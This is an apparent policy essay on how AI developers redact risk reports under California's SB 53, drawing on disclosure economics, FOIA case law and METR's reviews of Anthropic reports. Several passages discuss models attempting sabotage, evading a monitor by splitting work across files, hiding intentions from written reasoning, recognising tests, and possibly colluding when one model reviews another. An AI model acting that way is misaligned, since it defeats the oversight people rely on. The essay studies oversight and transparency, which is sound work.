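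A legislature therefore has considerable freedom to order the publication of future AI risk data if it announces the terms in advance, but less freedom with information that companies produced under a promise of secrecy. A new law could probably require next year's risk reports to include facts that SB 53 now lets developers redact. Ordering developers to publish the unredacted texts they have kept since 2026 would be riskier, because the state told them they could withhold those passages. Hattingh worries that unqualified exemptions will strengthen companies' expectation of secrecy every year they remain in force, and wants legislatures to limit the exemptions early.

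The comparison with pesticides is imperfect because Monsanto received a government registration in exchange for its data, whereas an AI developer needs no similar permission to release a model. Hattingh lists access to a state's market as only an arguable example of such an exchange. The exchange argument is even weaker when a law applies retroactively, as AB 2013 does to models released since 2022, because a company can no longer choose not to release them. SB 53 is fairly safe from this kind of challenge because, as Hattingh notes, it aims to prevent mass deaths and enormous damage, and it exempts trade secrets.

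### When the secret is also the safety argument

The hardest cases are redactions of information that competitors would pay for and readers need. Hattingh imagines a new and very efficient test for dangerous capabilities that a competitor could recreate after learning its basic idea. Even a general description would reveal the secret, so the developer could redact the whole procedure and still comply fully with the law. A real dispute of this kind could also arise over figures, such as the redacted estimate of training scale-up that METR examined.

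Hattingh proposes prohibiting trade secret redactions when disclosure is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how a developer manages them. A developer could still redact the information on another ground, such as public safety, and a legislature could declare that model weights always stay secret. Hattingh adds that, unless somebody contests a redaction, the rule would apply only when the developer itself concludes that readers need the information, that it cannot inform them without revealing the secret, and that no other ground justifies the redaction.

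This rule burdens a developer most when its safety technique is most valuable. The developer might base its public argument on a weaker technique that it is willing to share, or write a summary so general that it leaves out the secret. SB 53 leaves plenty of room for such a summary. "Reasonably inform" is also vague enough that a company and a regulator could disagree in good faith about what it means.

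The 1978 pesticide law made the results of safety tests public but kept manufacturing processes private, except in cases of serious risk. Suppose a developer's case for a model rests on a training step that stops the model from sabotaging research, and the same step cuts training costs by a third. Under a rule like the pesticide law's, the developer could write: "We are withholding one training step as a trade secret, and our conclusion depends on it. Models trained without this step attempted sabotage in 9 of 200 tests, while models trained with it attempted none."

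Most readers would learn what they need from those sentences, namely how much the conclusion depends on the missing text and what would happen if the step failed. They still couldn't tell whether the step had removed the tendency to sabotage or had only taught the model to recognise tests, because that depends on how the step works. An expert bound by a confidentiality agreement could look into this without destroying the trade secret. If the developer refuses even that, it should make a weaker claim in public, since it has chosen to withhold the evidence for the stronger one.

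### Secrets that belong to somebody else

Developers also hold other companies' secrets. They license data, buy software and hire outside testers, usually under nondisclosure agreements. The trade secret clause in SB 53 covers only the developer's own secrets, so a developer can redact a supplier's information only to "comply with any federal or state law".

How well a confidentiality agreement with a supplier justifies a redaction depends on the information. If the information is the supplier's trade secret, trade secret law generally forbids a developer that promised confidentiality from publishing it, and the developer can cite that law. If the information is merely confidential, as a supplier's name might be, only the contract prevents publication. Courts enforce contracts under state law, but it is doubtful that keeping a private promise counts as complying with a law. If it did, any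 two companies could create a ground for redaction by signing an agreement.

Martinez writes in the *American University Business Law Review* (November 2025) that a developer may therefore break its agreement by redacting too little or break SB 53 by redacting too much. Agreements usually allow disclosures that the law compels, but applying this exception can be circular. If SB 53 compels publication, the agreement permits it and there is nothing to redact. But if SB 53 permits a redaction, publication is no longer compulsory and the agreement still applies. Some disclosures under the act are discretionary, and Martinez thinks the usual exceptions probably don't cover them.

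Confidential filings can also be a problem when they contain a supplier's trade secret. The redaction clause covers published documents, so Martinez infers that developers cannot redact the summaries of internal-use assessments that they send to the state. Federal law gives immunity to people who reveal trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only for reporting or investigating a suspected violation of the law, which is not the purpose of a routine filing. In practice, a developer can often avoid the problem by leaving the secret out of the summary.

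Martinez recommends that companies rewrite their agreements to permit the safety disclosures that SB 53 requires or allows, perhaps with advance notice to the other party. A developer that signed an agreement in 2023, before anyone knew what the law would require, deserves some sympathy if the agreement prevents disclosure, but a developer that signed the same agreement in 2026 without an exception for safety reports chose to create that conflict.

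Contracts can restrict evaluators as well. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required developers to publish any limits they placed on an outside assessment or on what the assessor could tell the public, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The final act omits this requirement, so a developer can name an evaluator in a system card without disclosing that a contract prevented the evaluator from publishing its criticisms.

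### Personal privacy

Risk reports sometimes contain information about identifiable people, such as an employee who made a mistake, a contractor who tested a model or a user whose conversation appears in an account of an incident. Neither California nor New York lists privacy as a separate ground for withholding, so the developer must point to a law that protects the information.

Privacy is usually a good reason to remove a person's name from a report, but not to leave out what happened. For example, a developer can write "an engineer switched off the filter" without naming the engineer. Sometimes a job title identifies its holder, especially in a small team, and the developer may have to write "a member of staff" instead. Senior executives have a weaker claim to privacy when the report concerns a decision they made for the company, because readers may need to know who accepted the risk.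 Conversations with users need more care, since a person's circumstances can identify them even without a name. A developer can usually describe what the user asked for and what the model did without quoting either.

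## What a reader can infer from a gap and what makes a stated reason checkable

A reader can draw some conclusion from a gap in a risk report before looking at the developer's reason for it. Economists have worked out what to conclude in simpler cases, such as when a seller knows more about a product than the buyer. Their results suggest that readers should usually treat a gap as somewhat bad news, and that a stated reason should change their minds only if somebody can check it.

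### Why silence looks like bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that hold zero to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and cannot lie about it, but may leave the label blank. Buyers should assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have earned more by writing "at least three". They should read "at least six" as exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so. Sellers who foresee this will label their boxes accurately.

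In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but not misstate them. If reporting is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer assumes that any hidden fact is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by hiding nothing.

Suppose each item in a risk report has a reassurance value between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most reassuring, and all values are equally likely. If the developer published only items above 0.5, readers would know that the hidden items averaged 0.25. The developer would then rather publish an item worth 0.4 than let readers value it at 0.25. But once it published everything above 0.25, the hidden items would average 0.125, so it would want to publish still more. Economists call this unravelling, and it continues until hiding an item no longer benefits the developer.

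Real companies do hide things, and in 1983 Robert Verrecchia offered an explanation: unravelling stops early if disclosure has a cost. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, presents a simple version of this model, in which the cost might come from verifying the information or from letting competitors see it. Call the cost c, and suppose it is at most one half. The developer withholds every item below some threshold x*. Because all values are equally likely, readers expect a hidden item to be worth half the threshold, x*/2. An item exactly at the threshold must be worth the same to the developer whether it publishes or not:

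x* − c = x*/2, so x* = 2c

If the developer loses 0.2 by publishing an item, it withholds items worth less than 0.4, and readers infer that a hidden item is worth 0.2. The developer publishes an item worth 0.5 because it keeps 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 it would get by staying silent. It hides an item worth 0.3 because publishing would leave it with only 0.1.

In this example, readers who see a gap still expect the hidden item to be worth less than the average of 0.5, but they no longer assume it is the worst possible item. Their estimate is right only on average. A developer that hides an item worth 0.39 gets no more credit than one that hides an item worth 0.01, so the first developer has good reason to want to explain itself.

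### Where risk reports differ from the theory

A reader of a system card may not know whether the developer ran a particular test, whereas the apple buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples. Ronald Dye added this doubt to the theory in 1985. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer never ran the test, and that a developer that didn't run it can't prove that. In the version of Dye's model that Smith presents, with the same equally likely values, a developer that has a result hides it if it is below about 0.41, even if publishing is free. Readers who see no result also estimate the value at about 0.41, because many of the developers that publish nothing never ran the test.

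A developer can't use this excuse for a marked redaction, because readers know that the text exists. If publishing the text had no downside, they would infer a value close to zero. A developer with a bad result may therefore lose much more by marking the gap than by leaving it unmarked. This is a good reason not to let developers choose whether to mark their gaps.

Verrecchia also assumes that every item has the same disclosure cost. Smith notes that critics often object to this assumption, and it fits risk reports especially badly because the most alarming findings may also be the most dangerous to publish. If an AI model has written workable instructions for spreading a disease, the transcript shows that the model is dangerous, but the developer should still keep it secret. So a sound reason for withholding text doesn't show that the text is reassuring.

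Even a developer that redacts nothing has to choose what to include. Milgrom finds that a salesman will report the most favourable facts to a buyer who can take in only a few. A sceptical buyer then assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported. A reader who applied this reasoning to the "representative sample" of failures in Anthropic's August 2026 report would assume that the omitted failures were at least as bad as the worst one described, which may be unfair to Anthropic.

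People are often less suspicious than these models assume. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which one player could disclose private information to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of risk reports rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what was redacted.

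The theory also holds only if suspicion hurts the seller. Grossman's buyers can pay less for an unlabelled box, but many people who might be harmed by an AI model never buy access to it. Their suspicion has little effect on the developer unless customers, investors or officials share it.

### Why an unchecked reason adds so little

In the example with a disclosure cost, readers value a hidden item at 0.05 if they think the cost is 0.05, and at 0.4 if they think it is 0.4. A developer therefore benefits when readers think the cost is high. It can encourage this belief by writing "removed to prevent misuse", which is just as easy to write when it is false.

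Suppose that 20 of every 100 gaps hide a material adverse fact, meaning one that would make a careful reader less confident in the report's conclusions. If developers print the same reason beside all 100, the chance that any given gap hides such a fact is still 20% for a reader who sees that reason. Grossman makes a similar point about diamonds. A seller can guarantee a diamond's weight because the buyer can have it weighed and return it if the weight is wrong. If the seller makes a claim but won't guarantee it, buyers treat it as if the seller had said nothing.

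This is an extreme case, because something usually deters lying. Some employees would refuse to approve a false reason, and SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But these deterrents are weak if nobody is likely to discover the lie, and they do little to prevent reasons so vague that they are hard to call false.

US company filings provide some evidence on how often stated reasons can be trusted. Listed companies must publish their important contracts, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets them redact information that would help competitors and is not material to investors. Every company that redacts a contract under this rule is therefore claiming that the information meets both conditions. Bao, Kim and Su summarise their test of this claim in *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022).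 They used unusually heavy short selling, which is betting that a share price will fall, as a sign that managers had undisclosed bad news.

Companies with heavy short selling asked to redact more in the following quarter. Their profits and share prices tended to be worse after these requests, while companies that made requests when short selling was low tended to do better. Bao, Kim and Su concluded that some companies were protecting real secrets and others were concealing bad news. Investors could not distinguish the two groups by their stated reason, because all the companies gave the same one.

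*Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) calls the SEC's two conditions inherently contradictory, because information that would help a competitor often matters to investors too. The study found that share prices took longer to reflect new information after a company filed a redacted contract. Insiders also traded more; both their purchases and their sales increased, according to SMU's *Redacted* (2023). These findings suggest that some of the text redacted as immaterial mattered to investors.

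In April 2019, the SEC stopped requiring companies to get its approval before redacting a contract. Thompson and colleagues found that companies redacted more often afterwards. Some of the additional redactions may have been legitimate but previously not thought worth the paperwork. However, insider trading after redacted contracts also became more pronounced, which is harder to explain if the additional redactions were legitimate.

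### What a reviewer's check adds

Now suppose that a reviewer reads the full version and publishes an objection to any redaction that seems unjustified. The reviewer isn't perfect, and objects to 80% of the gaps that hide a material adverse fact and 5% of the others. For 100 gaps, the invented numbers work out as follows:

| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer does not object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
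| **Gap hides a material adverse fact** | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| **Gap does not** | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If the reviewer objects, the probability that the gap hides a material adverse fact rises from 20% to 80%, because 16 of the 20 objections are correct. If the reviewer doesn't object, it falls to 5%, because only 4 of the remaining 80 gaps hide one. Either way, the public learns a lot without seeing the withheld text.

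These results depend heavily on the reviewer's willingness to object. Suppose a timid reviewer objects to only 10% of the gaps that hide a material adverse fact and 1% of the others. If this reviewer doesn't object to a gap, the probability that it hides such a fact falls only from 20% to about 18.5%. The same problem can arise with a brave reviewer whose contract lets the developer delete criticism. Readers therefore need to know whether a reviewer read the text and whether that reviewer could have objected publicly.

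A check can also change what the developer writes. A developer that expects a reviewer to compare each reason with the missing text has less to gain from giving a false one, so fewer gaps should hide bad news. But the reviewer can test a reason only if it is specific enough that the missing text could show it to be false.

### How American courts made agencies explain themselves

The US Freedom of Information Act gives people a right to government records unless one of several exemptions applies. When an agency refuses a request, the requester can sue, but only the agency knows what the records contain. The law professor Robert Vaughn faced this problem when he requested the Civil Service Commission's evaluations of how agencies managed their staff. The commission claimed that three exemptions covered the documents, and supported this in court with little more than an official's opinion.

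Judge Wilkey (1973), in *Robert G. Vaughn, Appellant, v. Bernard Rosen*, explained that this was unfair to Vaughn, who could not dispute a description of documents he had never seen. A judge could read them privately, but there were probably many hundreds of pages, and no opponent would be there to point out weaknesses in the agency's claims. Agencies also lost little by claiming exemptions too broadly, since the court then had to sort out which claims were valid. Wilkey called it "preposterous" to suppose that all of the information was equally exempt on every ground the agency claimed.

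In Vaughn v. Rosen, a Freedom of Information Act case, the court ordered the government to divide the documents Vaughn had requested into manageable parts and match each part it withheld to a specific justification. Lawyers now call this list a Vaughn index. The act does not apply to private companies, but readers of a blanket note like the one on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report face the same difficulty as Vaughn, who could not check the government's reasons without seeing the documents.

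Agencies soon found ways to produce an index that explained very little. When a requester asked for the FBI's 1,665-page file on a woman named Carol King, the bureau marked each deletion with a four-character code that referred to a catalogue of standard explanations. The D.C. Circuit's *Cynthia King, Appellant, v. United States Department of Justice* (1987), a decision by the federal appeal court in Washington, rejected this system because the catalogue added little to what a reader could guess from the context. For each deletion, the court required the FBI to:

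- identify the document and the location of the deletion
- name the exemption
- describe the missing text as fully as it safely could
- explain why the text counted as classified information
- explain how disclosure would harm national security.

The court still allowed a single explanation for several deletions if it was accurate for each of them. It also objected to the FBI's long lists of possible harms. A list is reasonable when an agency doesn't know which harm will follow, but the FBI's lists were long only because its categories were so broad.

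The same problem recurred in *Wiener v. Federal Bureau of Investigation*, where another appeals court found that the FBI had copied its explanations from a master response used for many requests. The records concerned John Lennon, but his name did not appear in the original index.

In 2021, the D.C. Circuit considered FBI records about agents posing as journalists. Congress had by then required agencies to show that they reasonably foresaw harm from disclosure. The court held that agencies must explain how disclosure "would" cause harm, not merely how it "could", and that fear of embarrassment was not enough. It noted that the FBI's explanation closely resembled one the bureau had given in 2008, before Congress changed the law. However, the court let the bureau withhold emails in which senior officials discussed a crisis over undercover tactics, because the subject and timing made the harm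 clear. An explanation can therefore be short if the context already shows why disclosure would cause harm.

### What a checkable entry contains

A developer could write a similar entry for each redaction in a risk report. Each part of the entry should help a public reader or a reviewer test something:

| What the entry gives | What somebody can check |
|---|---|
| Location and length of the gap | Which part of the argument might depend on it |
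| Kind of content | Whether the ground plausibly covers it |
| Ground | Whether the law or the developer's own policy allows it |
| How disclosure would cause harm | Who could do something new with the text, and what |
| Why a summary would not do | Whether the developer removed more than it needed to |
| Materiality | Whether the conclusion depends on the missing text |
| Who has read the full text | Whether anyone independent could have objected |
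| When the reason lapses | Whether the developer restores the text on time |

The courts' requirements cover most of the upper half of this table. Risk reports also need the lower half, because their readers usually have to decide what to believe without seeing the withheld text, whereas a judge can order an agency to release more of it.

Evidence from company contracts suggests that a developer is badly placed to judge whether the text it withholds is material. It should therefore make a claim that a reviewer can contradict, such as "our risk rating would be the same without this passage". If it says only that the text is "not material", it can decide later what that meant.

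Developers also have little incentive to revisit old redactions. The FBI closed its file on King in 1952, so every document in it was at least 35 years old when the case reached the D.C. Circuit. The court ruled that the trial judge should not simply have accepted the bureau's view that the information was as sensitive as ever. If the entry gave a date or condition for revisiting the redaction, readers would not have to remember to ask.

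Writing a full entry for every redaction could take a long time if a report has hundreds of them. The developer could group redactions with exactly the same explanation. It could also let a critic choose a sample and write full entries only for those redactions. The sample tests the rest fairly well only if the developer doesn't choose it. In the dispute behind the D.C. Circuit's *Bonner v. United States Department of State* (1991), the requester chose 63 of 1,033 partly redacted documents, and the State Department agreed to justify each deletion in those 63.

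### One entry at three levels of quality

The invented sentence from earlier was "The monitor missed 6 of 50 sabotage attempts, all of which the model had split across several files." A developer publishes it as "The monitor missed 6 of 50 sabotage attempts, [ten words removed]." The developer could explain the removal badly, passably or well.

A poor explanation would be a note at the front of the report:

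> We have removed some text that could increase misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information.

Nobody could match this note to the ten words. Even a reviewer with the full version would struggle to call it false, because "could" and "or" make it consistent with almost anything.

A better explanation would be attached to the gap:

> We removed a description of the missed attempts to prevent misuse.

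Readers now know what kind of content was withheld and the reason given for withholding it, and a reviewer can confirm that the missing words describe the attempts. But readers still don't know how the words would help anyone, whether they affect the conclusion, or who else has seen them.

A good entry would take a short paragraph:

> We removed ten words from the second sentence of Section 4.2 for public safety. They describe a feature that all six missed attempts shared. Somebody who knew the feature could use it to get past the monitor, which we have not yet fixed. A more general description would still give it away. The words are material because a model that used this method regularly might escape detection more often than 6 times in 50. Two outside reviewers have read them and were free to publish objections. We will restore the words once the monitor catches such attempts, and will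 review this redaction by 1 June 2027 in any case.

This entry is worse news for the public than the other two because it reveals that the failures had a common cause. It also gives a reviewer plenty of grounds to dispute the withholding. The reviewer might know that other developers have already published the same method, or might think it would be safe to print "all six attempts used a method involving how the work was divided."

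### When the reason might leak the secret

Developers can explain many redactions in risk reports in detail without revealing the sensitive facts, as Wilkey thought agencies usually could. Naming the ground for a redaction, the outside readers or the date of the next review rarely endangers anyone. Other details may reveal what the developer is trying to hide.

Other parts of an entry can reveal more. If a developer redacts a partner's name but gives the exact number of letters, a competitor may be able to confirm a guess. An entry can also point to an unfixed flaw, or add a harmless detail that reveals something sensitive when combined with others. Differences between entries can be informative too. If a developer explains nine redactions in detail and writes only "security" beside the tenth, an attacker will know to investigate the tenth.

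These are good reasons to shorten particular entries, but the developer can still write the full entry and show it to a reviewer. The reviewer can then tell the public whether the short version is as complete as safety allows. This would also ease the circularity in SB 53's duty to explain redactions.

The order matters because a private explanation can replace a public one. Judge Wright (1976) dealt with this in *Harriet Ann Phillippi, Appellant, v. Central Intelligence Agency*. Phillippi, a journalist, had asked for records of the CIA's attempts to stop the media from reporting on a ship called the Glomar Explorer, and the agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed. The CIA was using the ship to try to salvage a sunken Soviet submarine, so admitting to the records would have revealed its connection with the ship, as the ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA*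 (2023) explains.

Lawyers now call this kind of reply a Glomar response. Wright accepted that a judge might have to read secret statements to decide whether the reply was justified. But the agency first had to explain its refusal publicly in as much detail as possible, so that Phillippi could challenge it. Judge MacKinnon dissented, arguing that Congress had already exempted the CIA from such disclosures and that the agency should not have to "over-prove the obvious". Courts still require the public explanation, although FOIA Wiki notes that they defer heavily to agencies and that requesters find this deference hard to overcome.

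A developer might want to give a similar answer about an unannounced model or a test it ran for a government. If it wrote "we ran no such test" whenever that was true and refused to comment otherwise, readers would soon work out that a refusal meant yes, just as Grossman's buyers work out what a blank label means. The developer would therefore have to refuse to comment every time, even when it had nothing to hide, which would deprive readers of some reassuring answers.

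For that reason, a developer should reserve this response for a few narrow subjects that it names in advance. It should explain publicly why each one qualifies and tell a reviewer the true answer. Anthropic has less room to use this response in its risk reports, because it has promised to disclose the existence of each redaction in them. That promise doesn't cover a separate document that the company never mentions.

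A refusal to confirm or deny also needs a review date. According to a later D.C. Circuit decision in *Phillippi v. CIA*, the new Carter administration abandoned the CIA's position after Wright's ruling and acknowledged the agency's role in May 1977, about two years after the first news stories about the ship.

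## Checking by outside evaluators, employees and AI models

Readers of a redacted report depend on someone who has seen the full version. For Anthropic's reports, they have relied on METR, some of the company's staff and, in August 2026, one of its models. None of these could publish the missing text, so their value to the public depends on what they could say about it and how freely.

### Anthropic's rules for outside review

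Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a risk report and send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Within a week, Anthropic gives the same report to one or more outside reviewers and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. The company hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the trust read the report, and may require this later. For now, reviewers may be commenting on a decision that Anthropic has already made.

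A reviewer must have significant experience testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and should know how such tests can mislead. It must also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic excludes teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on working with AI companies like itself. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic consults its board about the choice of reviewer and needs the trust's approval.

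Reviewers get nearly the full text. Anthropic may remove something from their copy only to obey a legal prohibition or preserve its legal rights, not merely because the text is sensitive or might leak. It can divide a report among several reviewers by expertise, as long as each section goes to at least one of them. However, a reviewer who sees only the section on biological weapons can't tell whether a redaction there weakens a conclusion elsewhere.

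Besides judging the report's evidence and reasoning, reviewers answer four questions about its redactions. Suppose the developer in the earlier example publishes only "The monitor missed [redacted]", which hides both the number of missed attempts and the method of evasion, and gives public safety as its reason. A reviewer might answer like this:

| Question | What the reviewer judges | Possible answer |
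|---|---|---|
| Scope | The general nature and extent of the redactions | "There is one, covering a test result and a method of evasion." |
| Justification | Whether the published reasons are right | "Public safety is a good reason to remove the method but not the result." |
| Balance | Whether the company weighed its legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency | "It could publish the result at little cost." |
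| Materiality | Whether a redaction bears on any disagreement between the reviewer and the company | "Yes. We trust the monitor less than the company does, partly because of this result." |

Anthropic asks about materiality only in connection with the reviewer's disagreements. This misses cases where a reviewer accepts the company's conclusion because of a redacted figure. The figure isn't material to any disagreement, but a public reader who can't see it may have no good reason to accept the conclusion.

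### When a review is compulsory

Anthropic must complete this procedure only when a report meets two conditions. One is that the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the company's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and further acceleration looks likely.

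The report must also be "significantly redacted", to the point that public readers can't meaningfully assess its conclusions. Anthropic's test is whether the redactions remove information that "a reasonable external safety researcher" would consider important for evaluating the overall risk.

The two conditions may often occur together, because a developer has most to hide from competitors when its models are very capable. But a heavily redacted report on biological weapons would not need a review if the models it covered were below the threshold for automated research. Anthropic also decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. In its table of thresholds, the company seems to promise an outside review whenever a model crosses it, because the table doesn't mention redactions. However, a footnote describes the table as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, so the narrower rule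 presumably applies.

Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request a review of all or part of any risk report, even one that meets neither condition. But Anthropic can carry out the review privately, in which case the public might learn nothing from it. The Next Web listed an outside review first among three things that would settle its doubts about the August report.

### October 2025: two redactions that mattered

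Anthropic tried out the four questions before it made risk reports part of its policy. On 20 August 2025, it gave a small team at METR a draft of the pilot report on Claude Opus 4 that showed the proposed redactions and the replacement text. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the redactions were relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, differences between model generations, and the progress of its internal research.

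METR found the redactions justified on balance and thought that publishing the missing text would plausibly help competitors. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that the company hadn't quietly changed anything else.

Only two redactions mattered to METR's assessment. Anthropic had removed an estimate of how much more "effective compute" it had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so a large increase would suggest a large jump in ability. It had also removed details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Those details helped show that the report's conclusions applied to both models.

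METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this evidence. In the final public version, the company added that it had shared with METR an estimate of the increase and some details of the differences between the two models. It left out the estimate and the details themselves, and METR agreed that it should. Readers learned what kind of evidence existed and who had seen it, but not whether the increase was large or small. They had to rely on METR's judgment of the estimate, which METR couldn't directly verify and had to accept largely on Anthropic's word.

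METR also checked things that the redacted passages would not have revealed. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that the company had not trained the model in a way that silently reduced a dangerous ability. METR published the list but could not publish the answers. To check the answers, it asked to interview employees who hadn't seen what the company had written. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them privately. METR had completed only one interview when it published its review, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

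METR's follow-up questions had more effect. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could hardly have discovered this by comparing the full and public versions of the report, since Anthropic itself had the facts wrong.

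### March 2026: disputed labels and a revised report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the report on Opus 4.6, which has five redactions. Anthropic gave a reason for each in a footnote, labelling four "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons". These labels are much easier to check than the general note at the front of the report, and METR disputed two of them. It found no intellectual property in one of the four passages, but agreed that the passage was commercially sensitive. It would have described the other disputed redaction as protecting "public safety and operational security".

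METR did not object to withholding either passage. But the first mistake could matter in a document that SB 53 requires, because the act does not allow companies to withhold text for commercial sensitivity alone.

METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would harm Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It added that Anthropic could publish some information from one passage with little harm, but didn't say which one. The redacted text did not greatly affect METR's conclusions.

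METR learned more through private correspondence with Anthropic, and it softened or withdrew several criticisms after the company answered its questions. For instance, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and METR considered the evidence from this scan significantly incomplete. Anthropic then explained that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that people had done a basic check of those, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed problems with its test of whether a model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. The problems meant that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than reported, but they also made METR slightly more suspicious of the report's other experiments.

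METR included these facts in its review, so the public learned some things that Anthropic had left out of the report. However, METR said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave out each piece of information it shared privately.

METR also published two versions of its review, one of the report it first received and one of the report Anthropic revised after reading METR's draft. The revisions resolved two significant criticisms and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommends the review of the original report. If METR had published only the later review, readers would not have known what Anthropic had needed to fix.

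### May 2026: nothing redacted and much unpublished

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) followed in May. This section of the company-wide February report had no redactions for METR to judge, but in it Anthropic relied on unpublished research tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a staff survey.

The survey was the main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw the questions and a summary of what happened afterwards, and learned three things that made the result much less reassuring:

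- The most sceptical answer available to the key question was that the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.
- The survey told employees that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".
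- Five participants had first given less reassuring answers. Anthropic contacted them, and four changed their answers. The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it was automating research. METR (2026) wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the original report.

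A reviewer who looks only at redactions would have missed all of this, because Anthropic had summarised the survey in a sentence and never put the details in the report. The four questions concern text that a developer wrote and then removed. Again, METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included the non-public evidence.

Asking reviewers whether the report contains enough information helps, but less than it might seem to. After Anthropic agreed to correct the miscounted answer, METR had no remaining complaints about how the company presented the available evidence, but it still thought the evidence was inadequate to establish the conclusion. A useful fifth question would be, "What did you learn outside the report that changed your view, and did the company have a good reason to leave it out?" METR partly answered this in its March review by labelling the criticisms that private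 correspondence had resolved.

METR's May review covered only one section, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic was right to redact appendix 7.7. METR also took 52 days after receiving the supporting material to send Anthropic its finished text, which suggests that 30 days may be too short for a review that goes beyond the report itself.

### August 2026: a review by Claude

For its August report, Anthropic also asked an instance of its Mythos 5 model whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes and began with a declared conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models."

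The model called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms, all of which Anthropic published. First, it wrote that part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Second, Anthropic's argument relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training that, according to the model, had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into the training data. Third, the model argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version of the incident it had redacted in full, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

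Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worth addressing the first two in more detail. The Next Web reports no specific reply about the redacted incident, so readers don't know whether Anthropic rejected the idea of an abstracted version, tried to write one and failed, or ran out of time. thezvi pointed readers to section 2.23.1.2 for the incident and worried that it might be worse than those Anthropic described.

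This objection is more informative than the model's praise. In the earlier example, the timid reviewer's silence gave readers almost no information, but an objection would raise the chance that a gap hid a material adverse fact from 20% to about 71%, because five of every seven objections would be correct. If a model is inclined to defend its developer, the same reasoning applies to its reviews. The model's objection was also specific enough for someone with the full text to check. Jurkovic and colleagues, who worked from the internal version of the same section, would be well placed to judge whether an abstracted version would have been safe.

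The model's approval of the rest is much weaker evidence. The section was about whether Claude models might be misaligned in ways that Anthropic hadn't noticed. If they were, the reviewing model might share the problem or fail to report it, so the check would be least reliable when it mattered most. METR had raised a similar concern in March, that a single model might miss something or that models might collude. It advised Anthropic to use several different language models for important reviews and to have people verify the results.

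Anthropic also wrote the model's instructions, chose what it could read and decided whether to publish the result. An outsider can't tell how many times the company ran the review. Saying that the model had "access to" the company's messages also doesn't show which ones it opened in 24 minutes.

Anthropic could test such a reviewer by taking an old report, removing 20 passages for good reasons and 20 for bad ones, and counting how many of each the model objected to. That would replace the invented percentages above with measured ones. The company could also give a competitor's model the same task, but it would have to trust the competitor with its internal messages. It could avoid this by using a model with public weights and running it on its own servers.

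### Employees who can read the full report

Anthropic's employees know the company better than METR does, and some of them know about incidents that never appeared in a draft. Anthropic explicitly relies on them, noting in its definition of a significantly redacted report that the 200 or more employees who see the unredacted text can raise concerns if the public version fits that definition.

The policy lets staff report possible breaches anonymously, to any of several recipients. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, to protect people from retaliation and to tell the board every quarter about the reports it receives. It also says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

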